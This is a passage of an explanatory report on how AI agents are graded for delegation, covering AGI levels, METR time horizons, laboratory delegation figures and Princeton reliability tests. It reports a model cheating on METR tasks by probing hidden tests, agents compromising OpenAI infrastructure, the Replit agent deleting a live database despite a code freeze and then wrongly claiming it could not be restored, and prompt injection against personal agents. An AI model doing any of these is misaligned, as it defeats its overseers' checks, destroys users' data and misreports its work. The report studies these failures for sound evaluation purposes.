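But the tasks testers invent are not a random sample of anyone's real use. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that there is no standard distribution of tasks for measuring general intelligence, and therefore no standard meaning of "atypical". For example, a forged picture of a rotten durian would be unusual in a general benchmark, but a company that sells expensive fruit online may regularly lose money to such forgeries.

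Rare cases can also be common as a group. If there are 1,000 unusual kinds of refund and each makes up one request in 50,000, together they account for 2% of requests, or 200 a month at the retailer. A tester might reasonably leave each one out of the benchmark because it is so rare.

How much a rare failure matters depends on how often people use the system and what each failure costs. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) puts ChatGPT's users at 1.2 billion a week. If each made one request a week, a fault in one request per million would affect 1,200 people every week. At the retailer, a fault in one request per 100,000 would appear about once every ten months. The managers could ignore it if it cost $60, but not if it exposed every customer's bank details.

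The argument also holds only if nobody is looking for failures to exploit. Meta pays people to find them in Muse, its personal agent, offering up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user (Sheasha, 2026, *How We Built Safety Into Muse*). A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user's wishes. Ordinary users would hardly ever write one, so it is a very atypical input by frequency, but an attacker who finds one that works can send it to everybody.

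Finally, Morris and colleagues write about whole tasks that nobody has tried, but an agent can also get rare cases badly wrong within a task it has passed.

### Knowing when to ask for help

Rare cases would do less harm if the agent recognised them and passed them to a person. Morris and colleagues regard this as part of the highest autonomy level, at which a system behaves as people intend without continuous oversight but consults them when necessary. The system needs to judge how well it is likely to do on a task and, afterwards, how well it did.

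If the retailer's agent would otherwise make 100 mistakes a month but recognised 90 of them in advance, it would refer those 90 requests to employees, along with any it referred unnecessarily. The other ten mistakes would get through because the agent didn't suspect it was wrong, for example when a forgery was good enough to convince it.

A high rating does not guarantee that a system can ask for help. Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn and to ask for help a key prerequisite for generality, but they leave open whether a benchmark should require tasks that test it. If a benchmark required a system to pass only "most" tasks, the system could fail every test of asking for help and still reach the capability level that the table pairs with full autonomy.

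### Measuring the levels since 2023

Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark, but Google DeepMind published a plan for one in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

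Under the plan, testers would give an AI system private tasks for each of ten faculties, give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and calculate the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. The resulting profile of ten percentiles would show the system's weak results, which a single level does not. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real settings, while one below the median on any of them would probably struggle in some.

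The comparison group has also changed, from people who have the skill in question to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This makes a high percentile easier to reach for uncommon skills. If only one adult in 50 can interpret a complicated contract, a system that does it no better than the weakest of them could still beat 98% of the sample. The same system would rank near the bottom under the 2023 scheme.

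The plan includes no scores for real systems, and its sample profiles are hypothetical. Good tests are especially scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so researchers can't yet test much of an agent's ability to recognize when it should ask for help. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition on the data-science site Kaggle to build the missing evaluations.

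Burnell and colleagues are also more cautious about basing decisions on a grade. They warn that a system may produce "wildly different results" when it repeats the same task, especially a complex one with several steps. They distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, including how readily it takes risks. They also say that cognitive tests cannot replace testing the system on the actual work, in the setting where a company will deploy it. The retailer would therefore need to test the agent on the retailer's own refunds, with its own payment software, regardless of the agent's profile.

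### Dots and Muse

The 2023 table gives an AI-powered personal assistant as its example of a fully autonomous system and marks it "not yet unlocked". In September 2026, two companies released products that roughly fit that description. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presented a personal agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals", and OpenAI launched Dots three weeks later.

Each of OpenAI's Dots agents has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the example of a Dot that watches an internet bill, notices a price rise and looks for a better deal. At first, a personal account needed a subscription starting at $100 a month, but on 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to its $20 plan. Meta's agent, Muse, can send email, book appointments and order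 groceries. *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (ABC News, 2026) reports that users have had it cancel forgotten subscriptions and return products.

One reading is that AI has reached the level the table required. These products do the kind of work Morris and colleagues had in mind, and *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (Dent, 2026) describes Dots as able to work "without any supervision or assistance". A worldwide release is some evidence for this reading, since "unlocking" means that people can deploy and adopt a system successfully.

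The table, however, requires Exceptional AGI, which means performing at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and there is still no agreed benchmark for testing whether a system has reached that level. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a different scale, on which GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Those scores don't establish whether Dots have reached the required level, because Dots run on newer models.

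The other reading is that companies did not wait for capability levels before releasing their products. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that the first release was small because Dots need a lot of computing power and because OpenAI and its users had to learn how people would use them. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company widened access after making its models more efficient, and that it said work with early subscribers had made Dots more reliable. These are normal reasons to release a product in stages, and none of them is based on a capability level.

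Forlini also reports that Dots now send different tasks to different models, some much cheaper to run than OpenAI's best. Even if the best model had reached the Exceptional level, a different model might handle a given task.

Meta's staff gave early versions of Muse access to their inboxes and calendars and let them run unattended, which, Sheasha writes, "didn't always work out as planned". He thinks any such agent will still make mistakes, however strong its model. Meta therefore designed Muse on the assumption that it may be under attack. Muse never sees the user's real passwords, and a separate program called Sentinel, which Muse cannot override, checks its dealings with the outside world.

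The second reading fits this evidence better, although neither company gave its agent full autonomy. Schenck (2026) reports in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* that Muse makes its own plan for a job and carries it out once the user has authorised it. With Dots, the user approves every purchase. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then confirms with a check such as a fingerprint, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*. A Dot is close to autonomy level 5 when it watches apartment listings overnight, but nearer level 4 when it buys a lamp.

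The purchase check also differs from the skill of asking for help because it applies to every purchase, so it works even when the Dot is wrongly confident. For actions in connected apps, OpenAI bases extra review on whether the action could affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. How hard an action is to undo doesn't depend on the model's capability, since a sent email is no easier to take back when a better model sends it.

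Constantin reports that OpenAI expects to relax the purchase rule so that users can hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. How far that goes will also depend on other businesses. United Airlines has said it will block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its site.

Personal agents also change the work of the retailer's own agent. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes an example in which Dots notices that a television has become $300 cheaper since the user bought it and starts a refund request once the user approves. If the retailer tests its agent on requests from before such products existed, claims written by other companies' agents will be out-of-distribution inputs, even if the retailer's agent has a high grade.

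### Capability thresholds that add safeguards

AI developers also use capability levels in their safety frameworks, but a higher level in these frameworks brings more restrictions. Morris and colleagues describe the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, which based its levels on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. For each level, the policy listed dangerous capabilities a model might have and the measures Anthropic should take to contain the model or limit its deployment.

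OpenAI introduced a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, to track and protect against catastrophic risks (OpenAI, 2023). A model that reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field needs stronger safeguards before release. In biology and chemistry, a model meets that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats (Sherwood News, 2025).

OpenAI applied that rating to ChatGPT agent, a forerunner of Dots, in 2025, and later to its model gpt-5-thinking. It was treating ChatGPT agent as capable enough to help make a weapon, but still too unproven to handle a bank transfer. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI had trained the agent to ask before making purchases and to refuse high-risk tasks such as banking. PC Gamer quoted Altman at the launch calling it experimental and "not something I’d yet use for high-stakes uses".

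These judgements are compatible because they need different evidence. To justify a safeguard, a developer only has to show that a model can do something harmful, or might be able to. A model that gives a would-be poisoner correct instructions half the time is already dangerous. A refund agent that is right half the time is useless, so the retailer can justify removing an employee's approval only by showing that the agent seldom fails, including on cases the test didn't cover. A capability level is therefore much better evidence for adding a safeguard than for removing approval, although a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability may still have it.

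Both kinds of rule can apply to the same agent. If the retailer's agent gets better at navigating the payment system, the managers may have reason to trust it with more refunds, but they also have more reason to limit which parts of that system it can reach.

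## Task length as a grade and the research work that laboratories delegate

Capability levels compare AI systems with people in general terms, so a manager still has to judge how hard a particular job is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead grades agents by the length of task they can do, measured by how long a human expert needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed with a stated probability. For example, an agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. This grade therefore includes a failure rate, which OECD levels and percentiles do not.

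A 12-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by how long it takes people, and does not mean that an agent can work unattended for 12 hours. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the grade is not direct evidence of how well an agent would handle refunds.

### How METR measures a time horizon

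To measure task length, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do most of the tasks under timed conditions. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.

An agent then attempts every task several times, typically six to eight, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. Reviewers also check for runs in which the agent cheated. The last step is to fit a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve that METR uses is

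p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is one half. The number b sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. With a high b, the agent completes nearly every task below its horizon and almost none above it, while with a low b it fails some short tasks and completes some very long ones. METR chooses the h and b that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

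Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80% the bracket is 1/4, and the horizon is shorter by an amount that depends on b.

A 50% success rate at a given task length could mean that the agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always completes half of the tasks and never the other half. METR found a mix of the two when it looked at GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks were in each group could delegate the reliable ones and keep the ones the agent always fails, but the horizon alone does not identify them.

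### From 50% to 99%

An illustrative agent has a horizon of 10 hours at 50% and two hours at 80%. Putting these into the formula gives

2 = 10 × (1/4)^(1/b)

so b = ln 4/ln 5, or about 0.86. The horizon at 99% is then

10 × (1/99)^(1/0.86) ≈ 0.048 hours

which is about three minutes. The same agent could be described as able to do ten-hour tasks or three-minute tasks, depending on the success rate someone asks for.

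The three-minute figure is much less certain than the other two. METR fits a curve to agents' passes and failures on tasks. It has plenty of both near 50% and 80%, but the estimate at 99% depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR tried several other shapes. The table applies three of them to the illustrative agent, with each curve drawn through the same two points, 10 hours at 50% and two hours at 80%.

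| Curve | Horizon at 90% | Horizon at 99% | Horizon at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, the usual one | 47 minutes | 2.9 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 46 minutes | 1.4 minutes | None |
| Weibull, borrowed from survival statistics | 41 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Cauchy, which allows many failures on easy tasks | 16 minutes | Under a billionth of a second | None in practice |

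The first three curves agree fairly well at 90%. By 99% they differ by a factor of two, and under the capped curve no task is short enough for 99.9% success. METR tested its curves by predicting results on families of tasks left out of the fit. The usual logistic, the capped logistic and the Weibull curve did about equally well, so the data give little basis for choosing among them. The Cauchy curve was not one of those three, but it shows how far two curves can diverge after agreeing at two points.

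METR noticed that agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and it took the cap of 99.5% from research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks about once in 100 or 200 attempts. If an agent fails one task in 50 for reasons unrelated to length, such as misreading an instruction, giving it shorter tasks will never bring its success rate to 99%.

These failures on easy tasks also distort the rest of the grade. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of just under 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. When METR changed the model's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 80% horizon rose to over two hours, but the 50% horizon dropped to nine hours even though the record was strictly better. The curve had sloped gently to account for the easy failures, and without them it could fall more steeply. The formula gives a 99% horizon of about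 20 seconds for the original figures and roughly four minutes for the altered ones, so a handful of failures on short tasks can change the 99% horizon more than tenfold.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another reason to distrust the extrapolation. The logistic curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian relaxed this assumption and reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, and rose roughly as assumed elsewhere. A manager therefore gains little by giving the agent shorter jobs within that range. The curve predicts that the illustrative agent will succeed on about 93% of half-hour tasks. If three-minute tasks are nearly as hard for it, its failure rate on those might be several times the predicted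 1%.

METR does not publish horizons at 99% reliability. Doing so would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. By the rule of three, an agent would have to pass about 300 independent tasks of similar length, without failing any, to support a failure rate below 1% at that length. The suite METR introduced in January has 228 tasks across all lengths, from about a second upwards, and running each one six times does not add independent tasks. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace to the published ones, but that forecast does not establish how long they are now.

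### Choosing a threshold

The success rate an agent needs depends on what happens when it fails. Suppose one of the retailer's programmers uses the illustrative agent for ten-hour jobs, which it completes successfully half the time. She spends an hour on each job briefing the agent and checking the result, and she does the job herself if it fails. Each job then takes her six hours on average, one for briefing and checking and five because she does half the jobs herself, so she saves four hours per job. For work that somebody checks well, a 50% horizon is a sensible guide to which tasks are worth trying.

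Her check has to be good, though. If she overlooks one failure in five, one in ten of the ten-hour jobs puts an unnoticed fault into the retailer's software. For two-hour jobs, where the agent succeeds 80% of the time, the figure is one in 25.

Delegating work without checking it can lose more time than it saves. If a fault takes 50 hours to trace and repair, an unchecked two-hour job saves two hours of work but adds ten hours of expected repairs. This can happen even with short jobs. A three-minute job fails only 1% of the time on the logistic curve, but if its faults take as long to fix, it saves three minutes and adds half an hour of expected repairs.

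Splitting a long job into pieces helps when a person checks each piece before the next one starts, but not when the agent does them all unattended. The curve gives 88% success on a one-hour task, so ten such tasks in a row would all succeed only about 28% of the time if their failures were independent.

A retailer's clerk might spend three minutes on a refund, so a ten-hour horizon is 200 times as long as the task. Even if the software curve applied to refunds, an agent with that horizon would be expected to make about 100 mistakes in 10,000 requests.

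A manager can also go wrong by comparing the horizon with the time experienced staff take. The people METR timed were skilled but unfamiliar with the project, and METR suggests thinking of them as new hires or freelancers. If a job takes the retailer's senior programmer one hour because she wrote the code, but would take a newcomer four, four hours is the length to compare with the horizon.

The tasks are also tidier than most office work, with clear instructions and results that software can score. The agents METR tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the tasks as contrived and the group of people timed on them as small and unrepresentative. METR has been open about the first problem, as Transformer accepts, and that problem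 matters less for a company with well-specified programming jobs and good automatic tests.

### When the long tasks run out

Horizons have grown quickly. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put an early version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, GPT-5 at three hours and 34 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 at five hours and 20 minutes, all at 50% success. By March, Opus 4.6 had reached 11 hours and 59 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, reached at least 16 hours, according to the technology news site The Decoder. METR warned at the same time that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

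The tasks had become too short for the agents. METR had raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the rest would take. The Decoder reports that only five tasks in the suite are 16 hours or longer, and METR says none is longer than 30 hours. When an agent passes nearly every task, there is too little data to show the task length at which its success rate falls, so the estimated time horizon depends on a few tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve.

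When METR removed the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours and 59 minutes to seven hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of the change came from a few research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop reflects the small number of tasks. A manager deciding whether to delegate a ten-hour job would find it within the horizon only if the public tasks were counted.

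The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimated lengths within a factor of four. The longest estimates are likely to be too high, since an unusually slow tester or a generous guess can make a task look long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error the size of the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the growth rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Forecasters care most about the growth rate, so this uncertainty affects them less than it affects someone deciding whether to delegate a job now, who needs the horizon itself.

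METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder*, on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Longer tasks can extend the scale, but they cannot fix a problem METR encountered in June.

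### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheats

METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same suite but did not get a figure it considered reliable. It caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

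METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours) but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

Whether to count a cheating run as a failure depends on the purpose of the measurement. Somebody worried about what the model could do might not count it, since the model may have been able to solve the task honestly. It makes sense to count it when the aim is to have work done as instructed. The 11.3-hour figure is the most relevant of the three for that purpose, but it combines tasks the model couldn't do with tasks it could have done honestly but cheated on. The size of the second group may depend on the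 wording of the instructions, as METR thinks its prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

Cheating is also a bad kind of failure for anyone who relies on automatic checks. The programmer in the earlier example could accept the 50% threshold and still save time only because she would notice when a job had failed. If she checks a job by running tests, and the agent has found a way to pass them without doing the work, she will mistake the failure for a success.

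METR could still draw a conclusion about danger from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI. It judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems and would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says that the review did not change its conclusions. The judgement was about a threshold for extra safeguards, and an interval from five to 40 hours is of little use for deciding whether to hand over ten-hour jobs.

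### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

AI companies now delegate large amounts of their own research to agents, which gives some evidence from outside the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 18 November, estimates that the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Success also varied with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports a success rate of 79% for checking on training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but a failure rate of 75% for complex inference code, which runs a finished model for its users.

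OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a 6 September post with the same main title, had explained an earlier version of the measurement. OpenAI used an AI agent to review researchers' sessions and classify whether each task had succeeded. Task length was an estimate of how long a person would have taken, since nobody had been timed doing the same work. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and did not plot points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

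Leaving out uncertain outcomes could make the published success rate higher than the rate across all the work researchers delegated. Success is easier to establish when code runs or a test passes than when a researcher asked for a good idea, and METR's results suggest that agents do better on work with a clear outcome. A classifier can also count false successes, like those GPT-5.6 Sol produced, as real.

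It also matters whether the agent succeeded unaided. In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention from a person. If 60 of 100 such tasks succeeded, fewer than 30 would have succeeded without help. A manager who removed the researcher because of the 60% success rate would therefore lose more than half of the successes.

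If success on these tasks falls with length as it does in METR's tests, a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks implies a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours or less. METR had measured far longer horizons, of 11 to 16 hours, for models released months earlier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at 80% success, where horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those METR horizons were estimated from the models' scores on another capability index, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation.

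The rest has several possible explanations, and Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret it. Researchers may give vaguer instructions than METR does, and a person's quick correction counts against an agent that is supposed to be working unaided. Researchers also choose what to delegate. If they avoid tasks they expect agents to fail, 46% overstates how well the agents would do on all research tasks of that length. But researchers who come to trust their agents more may give them harder tasks, which would hold the success rate down even as the agents improved. An experiment could separate these effects by giving agents a random sample of research tasks, including ones that researchers would have kept for themselves.

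Whatever the explanation, OpenAI's figure is closer than METR's to what another laboratory could expect from delegating its research, because it comes from tasks people wanted done, though it is still an average over OpenAI's mix of work.

### What Anthropic's 26% measures

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The share had been below 1% in February. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own models to rate who led the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it alongside measures of how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power.

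Anthropic's 26% is a share of work, so it cannot be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which is a share of attempts that succeeded. A laboratory could let an agent lead a quarter of its research even if half of the agent's attempts failed, provided that the failures did little harm and people caught them. Another laboratory might have a more dependable agent but not let it lead any research, for security reasons. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months shows that Anthropic's staff found Claude useful for much more of their work. It could also reflect growing comfort with delegation, like the rise in automatic approvals among experienced Claude Code users.

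The figure is harder to trust because Claude models rate Claude's contribution, and a model could share the blind spots of the system it is rating. Anthropic says it will give outside evaluators access to internal data and have them monitor such figures. One outside assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), has already examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Newsroom America, it found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

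Even a reliable estimate of the speed-up would not measure how often agents fail. If agents try five versions of an experiment overnight and four fail, the researcher may still be a day ahead in the morning. The same failure rate would be disastrous for an agent issuing refunds, because each failure would affect a customer.

### One length for different kinds of work

OpenAI's figures of 79% and 25% show what an average can hide. Imagine a team whose agent performs at those rates, with monitoring as 39% of its tasks and inference code as the other 61%. Its overall success rate would be

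0.39 × 79% + 0.61 × 25% ≈ 46%

which happens to match OpenAI's figure for two-to-four-hour tasks, though OpenAI's real mix contains many other kinds of work. A manager who saw only the 46% might give the agent the same freedom in both. Out of 100 tasks of each kind, it would fail about 21 monitoring tasks and 75 coding tasks. If the team then gave the agent nothing but inference code, its success rate would fall to 25% without any change in the agent or the length of the tasks.

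Monitoring has the better success rate, but it may not be the safer job to delegate. Faulty code often crashes or fails a test before anyone uses it, whereas a monitoring agent that misses a problem reports that there is none. If 79 of every 100 training runs had no problem, an agent that always reported "no problem" would be right 79% of the time but miss every fault. Before relying on a monitoring agent, a laboratory would need to know how well it did on the runs that went wrong, which may be rare.

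Task length is an even poorer guide to whether a model can do work that depends on judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the results. They found none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models are improving at evaluation design, and METR now rates systems such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. A model can therefore do programming tasks that take a person a full day and still be only borderline at a design task of the same length.

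In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's general capability index. Anyone who chose the top-ranked model on the index would still have needed a person to bring its work up to standard.

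A more useful grade would give a success rate for each kind of task at each length. OpenAI took a step toward this in September, when it sorted its agents' work using Epoch's scheme, which divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents produced, and people still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. Grading by both kind and length would require more data, however. Six kinds of work and five ranges of length give 30 success rates to estimate. By the rule of three, each combination would need about 60 independent tasks without a failure just to show that the failure rate is below 5%.

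OpenAI's experience in July also shows that what agents are permitted to do depends only partly on their success at tasks. Its agents' success rates had generally risen since January. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. In August it restricted its Astra model further because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical abilities in cyberattack. Researchers moved some of their training and experiments to other models, which they could still run in the less secure environments.

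## Princeton's measurements of agent reliability

METR and OpenAI count each task as a success or a failure, so an agent that writes a poor report and one that destroys a customer's data can have the same success rate. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database after its user had forbidden any changes. Researchers at Princeton University cite the incident as an example of what success rates leave out, and have tried to measure how dependably agents behave.

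### The Replit deletion

Replit is an online service whose AI agent writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent more than a week building an app with it and was delighted at first. He then ordered a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his explicit permission. The agent ran database commands anyway and wiped the app's live database. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the database contained records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

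The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, but The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Replit's rollback function restored it. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that undid database changes. On 20 July, Lemkin wrote that nobody could enforce a code freeze on such a service, and seconds later the agent broke another freeze.

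Most of these details come from Lemkin's posts and from messages the agent generated. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable" (Fortune, 2025). The agent said it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because language models readily produce plausible reasons for their actions, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

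SaaStr's account gives a more useful explanation. Replit used the same database to develop and run the app, which Lemkin had not realised. The agent had permission to change that database, and Lemkin's only safeguard was an instruction it could ignore.

Replit soon began giving each app separate development and production databases. It also improved the rollback function, gave the agent access to Replit's documentation, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. In September Replit (2025) added a setting for the agent's autonomy, from Low, at which the agent only works through a list of tasks, to Max. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify a production database at any setting and can read it only through a copy. Changes to the database's structure reach the live app when the user publishes a new version and approves the changes.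 A careless user can still lose data at that step, for example by not confirming that a column was renamed.

Separating the databases protects live data even if the agent follows instructions no better than before. An agent that ignores one freeze in a thousand still can't delete live records if the database rejects its commands. SaaStr was less satisfied with the planning mode, because that mode doesn't enforce a freeze once the user lets the agent work on the code again.

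### What the Princeton team tested

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think nobody can yet calculate this probability for general-purpose agents, because researchers disagree about what counts as a failure and an agent may receive almost any request. A retailer could come closer to calculating it for an agent that handles only refunds, because the retailer can define a wrong decision and has records of the requests it receives.

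The Princeton team measured agents on four qualities that engineers look for in aircraft, nuclear plants and other dangerous systems. Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it still succeeds after small changes to the wording, the data or the tools. Predictability is whether its confidence is a good guide to its results. Safety covers how often it breaks a rule and how much harm that causes.

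The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA's questions require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. The team used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set. τ-bench simulates customer service. In its airline tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer, changes bookings and issues refunds, and passes if the airline's database ends up as it should. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

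Each model attempted every task five times. Where possible, the team turned off the random sampling that normally varies a model's answers, but numerical rounding and changing server loads still caused some variation. The team also gave each task in five other wordings with realistic typos and abbreviations, made some tools fail, and changed data formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. A language model, GPT-4o, then read the record of the run to check whether the agent had broken rules or caused harm.

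### Success on repeated runs

For outcome consistency, let p be the share of runs in which an agent succeeds on a task. Its score on that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in half its runs scores 0, the lowest possible score. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs scores 0.8², or 0.64, and so does one that succeeds in only 10%. An agent that always fails scores 1, because the formula measures agreement between runs, regardless of whether the results are good.

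A success rate of 90% sounds dependable, but the chance of five successes in a row is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

if the runs are independent. If five customers send the retailer the same request, there is a 41% chance that the agent mishandles at least one of them.

As with METR's 50% horizon, agents with the same average success rate can behave very differently. Suppose two agents each succeed on 60% of runs across 100 tasks. One always completes the same 60 tasks and always fails the other 40, so it scores 1 for consistency. The other has a 60% chance of completing each task, so it scores 0.04. If each task is run five times, the consistent agent succeeds every time on 60 tasks, and the inconsistent one on about eight. Rabanser and colleagues, like Prunty and colleagues, favour the agent with predictable failures.

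The final results use a corrected formula. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, explains that the original formula scored every task with mixed results as zero, even one with four successes in five runs. With only five runs, the corrected score is slightly too high. Five results can't split evenly and sometimes all agree by chance, so an agent with a true success rate of 50% would average 0.2 instead of 0.

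The team also found that agents tended to choose similar actions on each run but perform them in a different order. Someone who audits refunds may find this inconvenient even when the outcomes are correct, because the logs for identical requests look different. The amount of computing also varied a lot between runs, especially on GAIA.

### Rewording a request

To measure robustness, the team divided an agent's accuracy after a change by its accuracy before the change. An agent that succeeds on 80% of the original requests and 68% of the reworded ones scores 0.85. Scores above 1 count as 1. The ratio compares totals, so an agent still scores 1 if rewording makes it fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail.

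Most models handled broken tools and altered formats well, but were often less accurate when requests were reworded. On the tracker, eight of the 15 agents score 1.00 for tool faults, while scores for rewording range from 0.76 to 0.96. Rewording reduced accuracy more on GAIA than in customer service, where the limited set of actions leaves less room for misreading a request.

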